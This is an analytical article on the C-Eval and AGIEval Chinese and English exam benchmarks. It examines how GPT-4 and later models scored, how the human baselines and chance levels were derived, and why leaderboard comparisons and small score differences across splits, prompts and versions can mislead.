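GPT-4's scores of 95.0% on SAT mathematics and 92.5% on gaokao English are dated now, but they were striking at the time. The SAT score depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4 got 64.6% when it had to answer immediately, and writing out its reasoning added 30 points. Reasoning also helped a great deal on AQuA-RAT, but it lowered the gaokao Chinese score by almost nine points, so the average rose by only two.

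ChatGPT averaged 43.2% with reasoning. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, averaged 27.6% over the 20 tasks, although its developers claimed it had over 90% of ChatGPT's quality. This result supports the C-Eval team's doubts about similar claims.

GPT-4's reported average of 58.4% covers 21 rows, although AGIEval has 20 tasks. The extra row is a control in which the team removed the reading passages from the SAT English questions. GPT-4 did badly there, as one would hope, and that lowered its average:

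- All 21 rows: 1,225.8 / 21 = 58.4%
- The 20 tasks: 1,200.6 / 20 = 60.0%

The human average of 67 also includes the control. AGIEval gives it the usual SAT figure of 66, though there is no sign that any human tried the questions without the passages.

AGIEval's average counts each task equally, as C-Eval's does each subject, but the weighting matters more in AGIEval. If every question counted equally instead, GPT-4's score with reasoning would fall from 60.0% to about 54.5%, because MATH and the two law tasks make up 37% of the questions and GPT-4 scores low on them.

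The 20 tasks are also a weak basis for comparing a model's Chinese with its English, because the exams differ. GPT-4 averaged 70.0% on the eight tasks from English-language sets and 53.4% on the other 12. LogiQA offers a fairer comparison. With reasoning, GPT-4 scored 57.8% in English and 57.5% in Chinese. Without it, the Chinese score was 9.5 points higher than the English score.

### Where the human scores come from

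For MATH, LogiQA and JEC-QA, Zhong and colleagues copied human scores from the original papers. For the other exams, they took the scores of an average test taker and of one in the top 1%, and scaled them so that full marks equal 100. A scaled exam score, such as one from the SAT, is not necessarily the percentage of questions answered correctly.

The College Board, which runs the SAT, reports a mean total of 1,050 for the class of 2022. The maximum is 1,600, but the scale starts at 400, so there are two ways to turn 1,050 into a percentage:

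- Share of the maximum: 1,050 / 1,600 = 65.6%
- Share of the available range: (1,050 − 400) / (1,600 − 400) = 54.2%

AGIEval's 66 matches the share of the maximum, a method that would give a candidate at the bottom of the scale 25%. Neither this nor the share of the range is an accuracy. The scoring guide *SAT Practice Test #1* (2015) explains that candidates count their correct answers and look up the section score in a table, so a point on the scale doesn't stand for a fixed number of questions. The choice of method decides whether GPT-4 beats the average candidate in SAT mathematics, since its answer-only score of 64.6% is just below the share of the maximum, 66, and well above the share of the range, 54. AGIEval also gives the same 66 for mathematics and English, which assumes that the average candidate is equally good at both.

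The LSAT figure of 56 is better. Wang and colleagues report that the median candidate in 2019–2020 scored 152 on a scale from 120 to 180, equivalent to answering 58.0% of questions correctly. AGIEval uses 56 for all three sections, which seems reasonable even for analytical reasoning, the section with logic puzzles about ordering and grouping. Zhong, Wang and colleagues gave nearly 100 of those puzzles to ten undergraduates with no LSAT training, who averaged 59.7%.

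The scaling method implies that the Gaokao averages of 64 to 73 come from marks for whole papers, including the essays and written solutions that AGIEval leaves out. Candidates may do better or worse on the multiple-choice part alone. The AQuA-RAT figure of 85 is a scaled score from the real GRE and GMAT, but most of the dataset's problems come from online workers.

The weakest baseline is the one for MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 problems to six university students, who had an hour and had to calculate by hand. They called the result "rough but informative". The students got 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 right, a mean of 72%. AGIEval's "average" of 40% is the lowest of these scores, from a computer science PhD student who does not especially like mathematics. Its "top" score of 90% is from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who lost marks only through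 arithmetic slips. With only 20 problems, the 40% has a standard error of 11 percentage points even as an estimate of that one student's ability.

The LogiQA scores come from three postgraduates who answered 500 of the questions. They averaged 86% in English and 88% in Chinese. For the "top" scores of 95% and 96%, Liu, Cui and colleagues counted a question as correct if any of the three got it right, so each person may have scored lower.

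For JEC-QA, AGIEval's "average" test takers were people with no legal experience, and its "top" ones were legal professionals, whose scores it labels as the top 10% of test takers. Unlike GPT-4, both groups had reference passages that a search program had picked from a law textbook and Chinese statutes.

### Did GPT-4 surpass the average human?

GPT-4 outperformed the average SAT candidate when it wrote out its reasoning. It scored 95.0% in mathematics and 85.9% in English, higher than any plausible conversion of the average candidate's total score of 1,050. Without written reasoning, it still outperformed the average candidate in English, but the mathematics result is uncertain.

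On the LSAT, GPT-4 beat the median candidate overall but was more than 20 points behind in analytical reasoning. Half the questions in a real test are logical reasoning, and the other two sections have a quarter each. With those weights, GPT-4 scored 70.2% and the median candidate 58.0%. Wang and colleagues had already roughly matched the median in 2021, scoring 56.8% with a system they built and trained specifically for the LSAT.

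The results don't support the claim about mathematics competitions. GPT-4's 47.7% on MATH beat only one of the six students, who dislikes mathematics, and by less than the standard error of that student's score. It was also the best of GPT-4's four results. The others were 35.7% without reasoning, and 15.1% and 25.3% with five examples. Zhong and colleagues still kept all three exams in the claim when they published the paper at a conference in June 2024.

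Even where the claim holds, "average human" means the average person who chose to take the exam. About 170,000 people take the LSAT each year, most of them hoping to study law, so they are not a representative sample of the population.

### Law questions with several right answers

GPT-4's answer-only scores on JEC-QA were among its lowest, at 33.4% for legal concepts and 31.1% for case analysis. Although each question has four options, 25% is the wrong chance level for these tasks, so the scores don't show that GPT-4 barely beat guessing. Zhong and colleagues named law as an area where models lack specific knowledge.

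About half of JEC-QA's questions have more than one right answer, and a reply counts as correct only if it contains all the right letters and no others, with no partial credit. Four options allow 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty combinations, so someone who picked one at random would be right 6.7% of the time.

Guessing one random letter per question does a little better. Single-answer questions make up 47% of the concept questions and 53% of the case questions in the full dataset. If AGIEval's sample has the same mix, this method would score about 12% on concepts and 13% on cases. With that mix, a model that knew every answer but gave only one letter per question could score no higher than 47% on concepts and 53% on cases.

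GPT-4's scores were about five times the 6.7% chance level. ChatGPT's 21.1% and 22.0% were about three times chance, though they would be below chance if each question had one correct answer out of four. The models may also have lost some marks by answering as if only one letter were allowed. Five worked examples raised GPT-4's scores by 7.9 and 6.3 points, to 41.3% and 37.4%, while its average over all rows rose by only 2.8 points. The examples may have helped by showing the answer format as well as some law.

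The scoring rule does not fully explain GPT-4's low scores, because people can still score well under it. In tests by Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, lay readers scored 76.9% on single-answer concept questions and 71.1% on all concept questions, while one of the neural networks tested scored 39.6% and 25.4%. GPT-4 scored far below the lay readers under the same rule, though the readers had legal texts to consult. Its scores are fair evidence that in 2023 it often failed to find the complete answer to a Chinese law question from memory, but not that it knew almost no law.

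### Version 1.1

Zhong and colleagues later changed the rule so that every multiple-choice question in AGIEval version 1.1, including those in JEC-QA and gaokao physics, has exactly one right answer. The chance level on these tasks is now 25%, so a score of 33% on the new law questions would be a much weaker result than GPT-4's was on the old ones. The change makes scoring easier, but candidates no longer have to judge every option and can stop at the first correct one.

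The team also added 2023 gaokao questions in chemistry, biology and physics, and corrected errors in the data. Scores on the Chinese tasks or the whole benchmark therefore can't be compared across versions, but scores on the English-language tasks, which didn't change, can be if the prompts match. ChatGPT averaged 42.8% over the 20 original tasks without examples or reasoning, and the team reports 46.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind it, on version 1.1. The easier law and physics scoring, the new questions and an update to the model could each account for some of that rise.

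The project's own leaderboard mixes results from versions 1.0 and 1.1. In its zero-shot ranking over all tasks, GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 successor to GPT-4, is first with 62.3% on version 1.1. InternLM2-20B, an open Chinese model, is second with 53.0% on version 1.0. Only an asterisk marks the difference in versions.

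## Do the questions test recall, reasoning or reading?

A subject label such as chemistry or law gives only a rough idea of what a candidate has to do. Chemistry questions, for example, can range from naming a compound to working through several lines of algebra. Most questions in C-Eval and AGIEval depend mainly on remembering a fact, calculating, deducing something from given rules, or understanding a passage.

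### Four kinds of question

One clinical medicine question in C-Eval is about silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing silica dust. The candidate must choose the diameter of the most harmful particles, and the options are over 5 micrometres, 4–5, 1–2 and 2–3. The answer is 1–2. Someone who knows that fine dust travels deeper into the lungs can rule out the larger sizes, but they must remember the range in the textbook to choose between 1–2 and 2–3.

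C-Eval's question about mixing a strong acid with a strong alkali also needs some recall, because the candidate must know how pH relates to concentration. But no textbook lists the answer for this mixture, so the candidate has to calculate it. The correct ratio is 9 : 1 and one of the wrong options is 1 : 9, so a candidate who reverses the ratio at the last step gets the question wrong.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate deduction with a puzzle from the LSAT's analytical reasoning section in which eight books go on three shelves. Each shelf must hold at least two books, and the bottom shelf must hold more than the top one. Two books per shelf make six, which leaves two to place. If one of them went on the top shelf, the bottom shelf could have at most three, the same as the top. The top shelf therefore holds exactly two books, and the bottom shelf holds three or four. Candidates can work this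 out from the rules alone, without any knowledge of law.

The answer to a comprehension question depends on the passage. Suppose a writer blames overfishing for the loss of a river's salmon, and the candidate has to identify the cause the writer gives. The answer is overfishing, even if the candidate knows that a dam did more damage. In AGIEval's four reading tasks, a question and its passage together average between 356 and 935 tokens, depending on the task. No other task averages more than 242.

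In AGIEval, GPT-4's answer-only accuracy on the SAT English questions fell from 88.8% with the passages to 51.0% without them, which gives some idea of how much the reading matters. The lower score is still twice the chance level, so GPT-4 could answer some of the questions from general knowledge, clues in the options or earlier exposure to the material.

Many questions test several skills at once. In another clinical medicine question that Huang and colleagues print, a 65-year-old man has been in a coma for ten hours, and his blood is acidic, with too much carbon dioxide and too little oxygen. The candidate must pick the treatment that is not appropriate, which is high-concentration oxygen, although the low oxygen reading makes it look helpful. A candidate can reach this answer by recognising that the man is retaining carbon dioxide and working out that a large dose of oxygen could make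 this worse. A candidate who remembers the rule from a revision guide can skip most of that reasoning and get the same mark.

AGIEval's tasks are uniform enough to sort by what they mainly test, although some fit partly into two groups. Law case analysis, for example, requires remembering rules and applying them. The table gives GPT-4's average accuracy across the tasks in each group when the prompt contains no examples.

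| Main demand | Tasks | Questions | Answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of subject knowledge | Gaokao geography, history, biology and chemistry; both law tasks | 2,859 | 57.7 | 55.8 |
| Calculation | All mathematics tasks; gaokao physics | 2,143 | 40.5 | 54.6 |
| Deduction from given information | LSAT analytical and logical reasoning; both civil service tasks | 2,042 | 56.0 | 57.6 |
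| Reading | Gaokao Chinese and English; SAT English; LSAT reading comprehension | 1,018 | 80.0 | 77.1 |

Recall questions are the largest group in AGIEval, mainly because of the 2,000 law questions. C-Eval labels its questions only by subject, so a similar count isn't possible there.

### Does written reasoning help?

Comparing answer-only and chain-of-thought scores is one way to check what a question demands. Chain-of-thought lets a model write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. That should help with calculation but do little for a fact that the model either has or hasn't learned.

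AGIEval's results mostly fit this expectation. Written reasoning raised GPT-4's average by 14 points on the calculation tasks and changed its averages on the other three groups by three points or less. One question illustrates the 30-point rise in SAT mathematics. The candidate must solve 3x + 4y = −23 and 2y − x = −19. GPT-4 rewrote the second equation as x = 2y + 19, substituted that into the first to get 10y + 57 = −23, and found that y = −8 and x = 3. An answer-only prompt does not let the model write down these steps.

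The LSAT's analytical reasoning puzzles plainly need several steps, yet GPT-4 scored 35.2% without written reasoning and 34.4% with it. So when written reasoning fails to raise a score, that doesn't show the questions test recall, because the model may be reasoning badly.

GPT-4's five-shot average on C-Eval was almost the same with reasoning (68.3%) as with answers only (68.7%). With reasoning, its score rose in 21 subjects, fell in 26 and stayed the same in five. The table shows some of the larger changes, with two weaker models for comparison.

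| Subject | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Claude-instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| College physics | 50.6 → 60.2 | 35.8 → 35.2 | 35.8 → 31.3 |
| Probability and statistics | 53.6 → 62.0 | 33.7 → 42.8 | 34.9 → 31.9 |
| High school physics | 69.1 → 61.1 | 43.4 → 34.9 | 44.0 → 26.9 |
| Middle school chemistry | 81.1 → 71.4 | 71.4 → 60.0 | 58.4 → 59.5 |
| Law | 60.6 → 54.8 | 43.9 → 34.8 | 38.0 → 33.0 |
| Legal professional | 54.4 → 48.4 | 44.7 → 32.6 | 39.5 → 30.2 |
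| All 52 subjects | 68.7 → 68.3 | 54.4 → 50.0 | 45.9 → 44.5 |

Huang and colleagues say the averages stayed flat because many C-Eval subjects need little reasoning, in which case extra steps can hurt performance, and because some models had no training in written reasoning. The first reason can't explain why GPT-4 gained almost ten points in college physics but lost eight in high school physics, since both subjects involve calculation. Chance may explain part of the difference, because these subjects have roughly 175 to 220 test questions each, which gives a single score a standard error of three or four points.

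The drop in law is more convincing, because all three models scored lower in both law subjects, and by more than they did on average. A plausible explanation is that a model can't work out a legal rule it hasn't learned, and if it writes down a wrong rule, it will probably follow it. In that case, these models would be limited by recall, but the questions could still require legal reasoning, because a candidate has to know the rule before applying it.

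Some apparent gains from reasoning may come from the format. Huang and colleagues cite ChatGLM-6B's improvement from 20.2% to 41.0% in middle school physics, but 20.2% is below chance, which again suggests that many answer-only replies contained no letter. However, Zhong and colleagues warn that chat models may write out reasoning without being asked, which would raise their answer-only scores and make the benefit of reasoning look smaller than it is.

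The language of the question also matters. On the civil service logic questions, which are the same in both languages, reasoning raised GPT-4's English score by 8.5 points and lowered its Chinese score by 1.3. ChatGPT showed the same pattern. Zhong and colleagues report a similar split between English and Chinese mathematics, but that evidence is weaker because the exams are different and GPT-4's score on the gaokao multiple-choice mathematics questions rose by 3.7 points.

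Developers now train many models to reason at length before answering, and some models do so selectively. ByteDance Seed's *Introduction to Techniques Used in Seed1.6* describes Seed1.6-AdaCoT, a 2025 model that learned when to write out its reasoning. On two sets of hard competition mathematics, it wrote out its reasoning for 90% to 100% of the problems and performed about as well as a version that always reasoned. On easier tests it wrote less and lost no accuracy. These are the developer's own results, but they agree with the broad pattern from 2023 that written reasoning helped most with mathematics.

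### What went wrong in ChatGPT's answers

Zhong and colleagues also looked at the reasoning itself. They set out to sample 100 wrong answers from ChatGPT for each task, using the setting with written reasoning and no examples. PhD students and professional researchers then gave each answer a 1 or a 0 on four points:

- understanding: whether ChatGPT grasped the meaning of the question
- knowledge: whether it recalled the right facts or formulas
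- reasoning: whether its steps or its approach were correct
- calculation: whether it did the arithmetic and algebra correctly

They left out knowledge and calculation for tasks that hardly need them, such as the LSAT.

ChatGPT did best on understanding. It recognised, for instance, that "could be true except" means "cannot be true". Its knowledge was adequate for mathematics and logic but patchy in law, biology and physics. It calculated better in mathematics than in chemistry and biology, where it often had to substitute chemical elements for symbols. Its reasoning was the weakest of the four skills. In one puzzle, the rule was that if Myers is on a team, neither Ortega nor Paine can be. ChatGPT rejected a team that included Ortega and Paine, although Myers wasn't on it. In a biology question, it started with labelled amino acids and later wrote as if the label were on the tRNA, the molecule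 that carries them.

These categories are hard to separate. In another puzzle, Kevin and Rebecca had to lead sessions on the same day, and Kevin's was in the morning. ChatGPT concluded that Rebecca's was also in the morning. Zhong and colleagues class this as a lack of common sense about mornings and days, but it could equally count as a faulty deduction.

Because the annotators saw only wrong answers, their scores don't show how often ChatGPT reasons well overall. A wrong answer must contain a mistake, so low marks for reasoning are partly a result of the sampling. The method also misses correct answers with bad reasoning, such as the computer architecture example in the C-Eval paper. Some samples must also have been smaller than planned, because ChatGPT scored 84.3% on the 306 gaokao English questions, which leaves about 48 wrong answers.

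### Local knowledge and political theory

A good deal of C-Eval tests knowledge of China, including its history, literature, law and tax rules. The college level also includes four courses that Chinese universities require undergraduates to take: Marxism, Mao Zedong Thought, Ideological and Moral Cultivation, and Modern Chinese History. The full title of the Mao course adds "the theoretical system of socialism with Chinese characteristics", so it extends to later Communist Party doctrine. The four courses supply 887 questions, about 6% of the benchmark, and have almost 8% of the weight in the subject average.

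Tsinghua's GLM-130B did unusually well in these four courses. It averaged 64.0%, 20 points above its overall score, while ChatGPT averaged 59.7%, less than nine points above its own. On Mao Zedong Thought, GLM-130B scored 67.6% with no examples, against 56.6% for ChatGPT, although ChatGPT was seven points ahead over all subjects. The most likely reason is that GLM-130B's training data contained more Chinese text. GPT-4 still beat both on Mao Zedong Thought, with 74.9%.

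It is less clear what "knowledge" means in these subjects. The correct answer to a question about political doctrine depends on who writes the syllabus, unlike the boiling point of a liquid. For example, the right answer to an exam question about the "principal contradiction" in Chinese society changed in 2017, when the Communist Party changed its official account. A high score shows that a model can reproduce the official position, but not that the position is true or that the model would defend it in a conversation.

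Law is similar in that its answers also follow an official text. But a statute determines what the law is, whereas a textbook can't determine whether a political theory is correct or a historical judgement fair. A developer building a tutor for Chinese students would reasonably want a high score in these courses. Someone comparing models for other purposes could leave them out. Doing so would change the 2023 results only slightly, increasing ChatGPT's lead over GLM-130B from 7.0 points to about 7.9.

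### One ability or many?

With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 beat ChatGPT in all 52 C-Eval subjects, and ChatGPT beat Claude-instant in all but high school physics. This consistency suggests that the 52 subject scores don't measure 52 separate things. GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT on the physicians' exam was 16.2 points, close to its overall lead of 15.4, so it is weak evidence of any special strength in medicine.

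Other benchmarks show the same pattern. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 base models on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component was close to an average of all the tests and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave extra weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97%.

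Ruan and colleagues then compared the components with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. Within a family of models, such as the different sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the relationship was close to a straight line:

S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

Here S is a model's score on a component, C is its training compute, and θ and ν are constants for the family. For the first component, this line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family. Within a family, each tenfold increase in compute therefore raised general capability by about the same amount, but that amount differed between families.

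The analysis included MMLU, a similar benchmark, but not C-Eval or AGIEval. We can reasonably guess that a general component also explains much of the variation in C-Eval's subject scores.

How much the first component explains depends on which models one compares. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that it captured only about half the variation in a newer collection of benchmarks. Epoch AI also combines 39 benchmarks into a single index of capability, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places model capability and benchmark difficulty on one numerical scale. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (1 would mean that both put the models in the same order). It cautions that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. A model from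 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test.

Model size creates a similar problem. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in these analyses is largely a stand-in for size. Larger models tend to know more law and be better at mathematics, so the two scores rise together even if the abilities are distinct. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which then produce the benchmark scores with some measurement error. The statistical model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the method of Ruan and colleagues did.

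Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general component. Models may have one underlying ability that makes them better at everything as it improves, or many unrelated abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the second explanation in its data. A weaker component separates models that are good at computer-based office tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models rank highest on this component, which matches the company's apparent priorities.

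If subject scores reflect one underlying ability, a higher score on the accountants' exam probably goes with improvement in other accounting tasks. The same rise could come from training on accounting questions alone if the scores reflect many separate abilities. The correlations fit both explanations, but exceptions to the general pattern are more informative. GLM-130B beat ChatGPT in only seven of C-Eval's 52 subjects, and its three largest leads were all in subjects that require knowledge of China.

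### Full gaokao papers

Since 2024, several groups have given models complete gaokao papers, including the essays and written solutions that C-Eval and AGIEval leave out. That year, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested six open models and GPT-4o in three subjects. Asia News Network's *AI scores high in China’s ‘gaokao’ language tests, low in math* (2024) reports that the models averaged 81% in English, 67% in Chinese and 36% in mathematics. Global Times' *AI models get poor score when tackling gaokao questions* reports that at least three teachers with gaokao marking experience graded the papers anonymously. Some models lost marks in the English essay because they exceeded the word limit, whereas human candidates more often write too little.

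In 2025, ByteDance tested its own Seed1.6-Thinking on the full range of gaokao subjects. AI在线's *Dou Bao AI's Gaokao Score Reaches the Threshold for Tsinghua* reports that it scored 683 out of 750 in the arts subjects and 648 in the sciences, and that these scores are at the level Tsinghua and Peking universities require.

A larger trial followed in June 2026, which the Guangzhou newspaper *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026) describes in *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评*. Eight models each got one attempt at every question, with the same prompt and the highest reasoning setting. Two senior teachers marked the written answers without knowing which model had produced them. Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for the highest total on the physics track with 708 out of 750.

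The models often lost marks for things that a multiple-choice test can't detect. Their essays scored between 53 and 57 out of 60. The best, by Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, lost one mark for its length and two for a weak ending and an ordinary theme. The lowest-scoring essay, by GLM-5.2, relied on familiar examples and treated them too briefly. In mathematics, some models reached the right result but skipped steps or used methods outside the school syllabus, which can lose marks. Spark X2 lost two of the 17 marks on one of the hardest problems because it used university notation.

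智东西's *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026) reports that Tencent's assistant Yuanbao did even better in mathematics, getting full marks on that year's national paper. Yuanbao also got 142 out of 150 in Chinese, and lost most of the other eight marks on the essay and other open-ended questions. Two years earlier, the models in the Shanghai trial averaged 36% in mathematics. The papers, models and markers were different, but a gap that large must mostly reflect better models.

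The totals from the newspaper's trial are less exact than they look. The testers pieced the exam together from versions circulating online, and used Shandong's geography paper because they couldn't get a complete copy of Guangdong's. They also tested the models after the exam, through each model's public website, and the newspaper doesn't say whether the models could search for published answers.

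## How are the scores used to compare models?

The C-Eval team wrote in the benchmark's instructions that it hoped developers would use it to track progress and find their models' strengths and weaknesses. The team also kept an official public leaderboard, which GPT-4 led for only six weeks. In a copy from July 2023, ChatGLM2, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, is first with 71.1%, and GPT-4 is second with 68.7%.

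ChatGLM2's lead came from subjects where Chinese training text helps most. It was 9.2 points ahead of GPT-4 in the humanities and 4.0 ahead in social science, but 2.7 behind in STEM and 4.9 behind on C-Eval Hard. Small models also improved quickly. ChatGLM-6B scored 38.9% in May 2023, and ChatGLM2-6B, its successor of about the same size, scored 51.7% in June. Wizwand's *General Knowledge Evaluation on C-Eval (test)*, a list of published results, has ChatGLM3-6B-Base at 67.2% by March 2024, just below GPT-4's 2023 score. Alibaba's larger Qwen-14B is higher, at 71.8%.

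Qwen-14B scores lower than GPT-4 on AGIEval, so the result above doesn't make it a better model. Qwen-14B has 52.0% in the zero-shot ranking that Zhong and colleagues maintain, while GPT-4 scored 56.4% in 2023 with no examples and no written reasoning.

C-Eval's ranking is closer to a collection of best results than to a controlled comparison. The C-Eval team notes that it tested only 11 of the 32 models itself and that developers submitted the other 21 results. Entries could be zero-shot or few-shot, and where the team had tried both, it listed the setting with the higher average. GPT-4's 68.7% therefore comes from prompts with five examples, and GLM-130B's 44.0% from prompts with none. Because listing was optional, a developer could also test several versions and publish only the best result.

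### A cheap test for base models

Developers still regularly report scores on both benchmarks for base models. These models can't yet hold a conversation or use software tools to carry out a task, as many newer tests require, but they can answer multiple-choice questions. Producing one letter takes little computing time, and because C-Eval's questions haven't changed, developers can compare a new model with one from years ago.

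In *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation*, Cui and Yao (2024) used C-Eval to help decide whether to expand a model's vocabulary for Chinese. They trained Mixtral-8x7B, a mainly English model, further on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text. One version kept Mixtral's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and another added about 23,000, nearly all of them Chinese. The larger vocabulary cut the number of tokens in a Chinese text by a third, which reduces the computation needed to process it. But after the same training, the version with the larger vocabulary scored 48.9% on C-Eval, compared with 54.2% for the version with the original vocabulary. On CMMLU, the scores were 46.5% and 51.0%. Similar drops on two separate sets of questions were a good reason to keep the original vocabulary.

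### Scores in late 2026

The best C-Eval scores are now around 93%. The table includes the leading published results and a few others for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Kind | C-Eval | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | Alibaba | Assistant | 93.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | DeepSeek | Base | 93.1 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba | Assistant | 93.0 | – |
| Kimi K2 Base | Moonshot AI | Base | 92.5 | – |
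| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | DeepSeek | Base | 92.1 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-Base | DeepSeek | Base | 92.1 | 83.4 |
| Hy4 flash Base | Tencent | Base | 92.0 | – |
| Hy3 preview-Base | Tencent | Base | 89.8 | – |
| Granite 4.1 30B Base | IBM | Base | – | 69.2 |
| Mistral Small 3 24B Base | Mistral AI | Base | – | 65.8 |

The DeepSeek figures come from the company's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and the Hy3 figure comes from the model card (a page of documentation) for Tencent's *Hy3 preview*. The Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral figures come from LLM Stats, a website that compiles benchmark results. It labels all 17 of its C-Eval scores as self-reported and none as verified. A similar site, LLM Reference, quotes the Hy4 and Granite scores from the developers' model cards. The row it copies for Hy4 flash also includes a score of 95.0% for another model, whose name the site omits.

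Sites that rank models can leave out the best results. LLM Stats puts Mistral Small 3 first on AGIEval because its list of ten models includes none from DeepSeek, whose best score is almost 19 points higher.

Testers also get different scores for the same model. LLM Stats lists 92.5% for Kimi K2 Base, a trillion-parameter model from *Kimi K2* (2025). Tencent got 91.5% when it tested the model with five examples in the prompt. That difference is larger than the gap between first and third place in the table.

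### Why two scores may not be comparable

One common reason is that the scores come from different splits. Cui and Yao tested six models on both C-Eval splits.

| Model | Validation, zero-shot | Test, zero-shot | Validation, five-shot | Test, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-13B | 40.6 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-13B | 44.3 | 42.6 | 45.9 | 44.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47.3 | 46.1 | 54.6 | 50.3 |
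| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 51.6 | 48.7 | 54.0 | 50.7 |
| Chinese-Mixtral | 45.8 | 43.1 | 54.2 | 49.1 |
| Chinese-Mixtral-Instruct | 51.7 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 51.5 |

All six models did better on the validation split than on the test split in both settings. With five examples, the gap was 4.3 points for Mixtral-8x7B, compared with 1.2 for GPT-4 in 2023. The validation questions may be slightly easier for these models, or some of the public answers may have been in their training data. The choice of split also affects the ranking. Mixtral-8x7B beats its Instruct version by 0.6 points on the validation split but loses by 0.4 on the test split.

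A developer may report the validation score simply because it is easier to get. In notes hosted on OpenI, a Chinese code-sharing platform, ChatGLM2's developers supply a script that scores the validation split. Getting a test score requires a change to the script and an upload to the C-Eval site. The developers warn that their published results came from an internal program and may differ slightly from what the script produces.

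Training a model as an assistant can raise or lower its score. The model cards for DeepSeek-V2 give 81.7% for the base model and 78.0% for the final chat version. Mixtral's Instruct version beat its base model by 2.6 points on the test split when the prompt contained no examples.

AGIEval scores also depend on the prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 83.1% for the V4-Pro base model with no examples in the prompt. Three months later, the V4.1-Flash report gave the same model 84.4% with three to five examples. Such differences can make comparisons misleading. LLM Reference lists IBM's three-billion-parameter Granite 4.0 Micro at 64.3%, above the newer and larger Granite 4.1 8B at 61.7%. But Micro is an assistant model that wrote out its reasoning, while the 8B model is a base model that was given three worked examples.

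Some developers report only part of AGIEval. Baichuan, a Chinese company, tested its 7B model only on the questions with four options and one right answer. This excludes the LSAT and both sets of short-answer mathematics. The scores for Meta's Llama 3 on the project's leaderboard cover only the English multiple-choice tasks. The 8B model scored 45.9%, the 70B model 63.0%, and a version with over 400 billion parameters 69.9%. GPT-4o has six scores on the same leaderboard, all on version 1.1.

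| Tasks | GPT-4o, zero-shot | GPT-4o, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| English, multiple choice | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Chinese, multiple choice | 63.3 | 71.9 |
| All 20 tasks | 62.3 | 69.0 |

The overall score is lower than both language scores because only the overall score includes the two short-answer tasks. A developer who compared a new model's English few-shot score with GPT-4o's overall zero-shot score would give the new model an advantage of about nine points.

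### How large must a lead be?

Even when two tests use the same procedure, a small lead may come from the choice of questions. If a model has a probability *p* of answering a question of this kind correctly, its accuracy on *n* questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. For a score of 93% on C-Eval, this gives:

- Test split: 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 12,342) = 0.45 points
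- Validation split: 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 1,346) = 1.36 points

The true margins are a little wider because C-Eval's main score is a subject average.

Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than comparing them on different ones, because the difficulty of the set affects both scores. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right affect the difference between their scores. If there are *d* such questions out of *n* in total, that difference has a standard error of about √*d*/*n*.

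Qwen3.6 Plus leads Qwen3.5-397B-A17B by 0.3 points, or about 37 questions on C-Eval's test split. If only one of the two models is right on 4% of the questions (494), the lead has a standard error of √494 / 12,342, or 0.18 points, and a 95% margin of error of 0.35 points. The lead could therefore be due to chance. On the validation split, the same lead would be four questions, with a margin of about 1.1 points.

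In both of its 2026 reports, DeepSeek treats scores within 0.3 points of each other as equal. This margin is sensible for the test split but too narrow for the validation split, and DeepSeek doesn't state in its tables which split it used. V4-Pro's one-point lead over V4-Flash on C-Eval is probably real if the scores come from the test split, but could be luck if they come from the validation split.

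AGIEval has a wider margin of error than C-Eval because it has fewer questions and some of its tasks are small. At a score of 84%, the margin is about one point, so the three DeepSeek models in the table are hard to rank.

### Little room left at the top

Qwen-72B had reached 83.3% on C-Eval by the end of 2023, almost 15 points above GPT-4's score from that May. Models took until 2026 to gain another ten points. As scores approach the ceiling, even a substantial improvement in a model raises its score only slightly, as DeepSeek's results for its own base models show.

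| Benchmark | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash | Errors removed from V4-Flash to V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 92.1 | 93.1 | 92.1 | 13% |
| AGIEval | 83.9 | 84.4 | 83.4 | 3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 | 16% |
| SuperGPQA | 46.5 | 53.9 | 53.1 | 14% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 | 36% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions in many subjects, and SimpleQA Verified has questions with short factual answers and no options.

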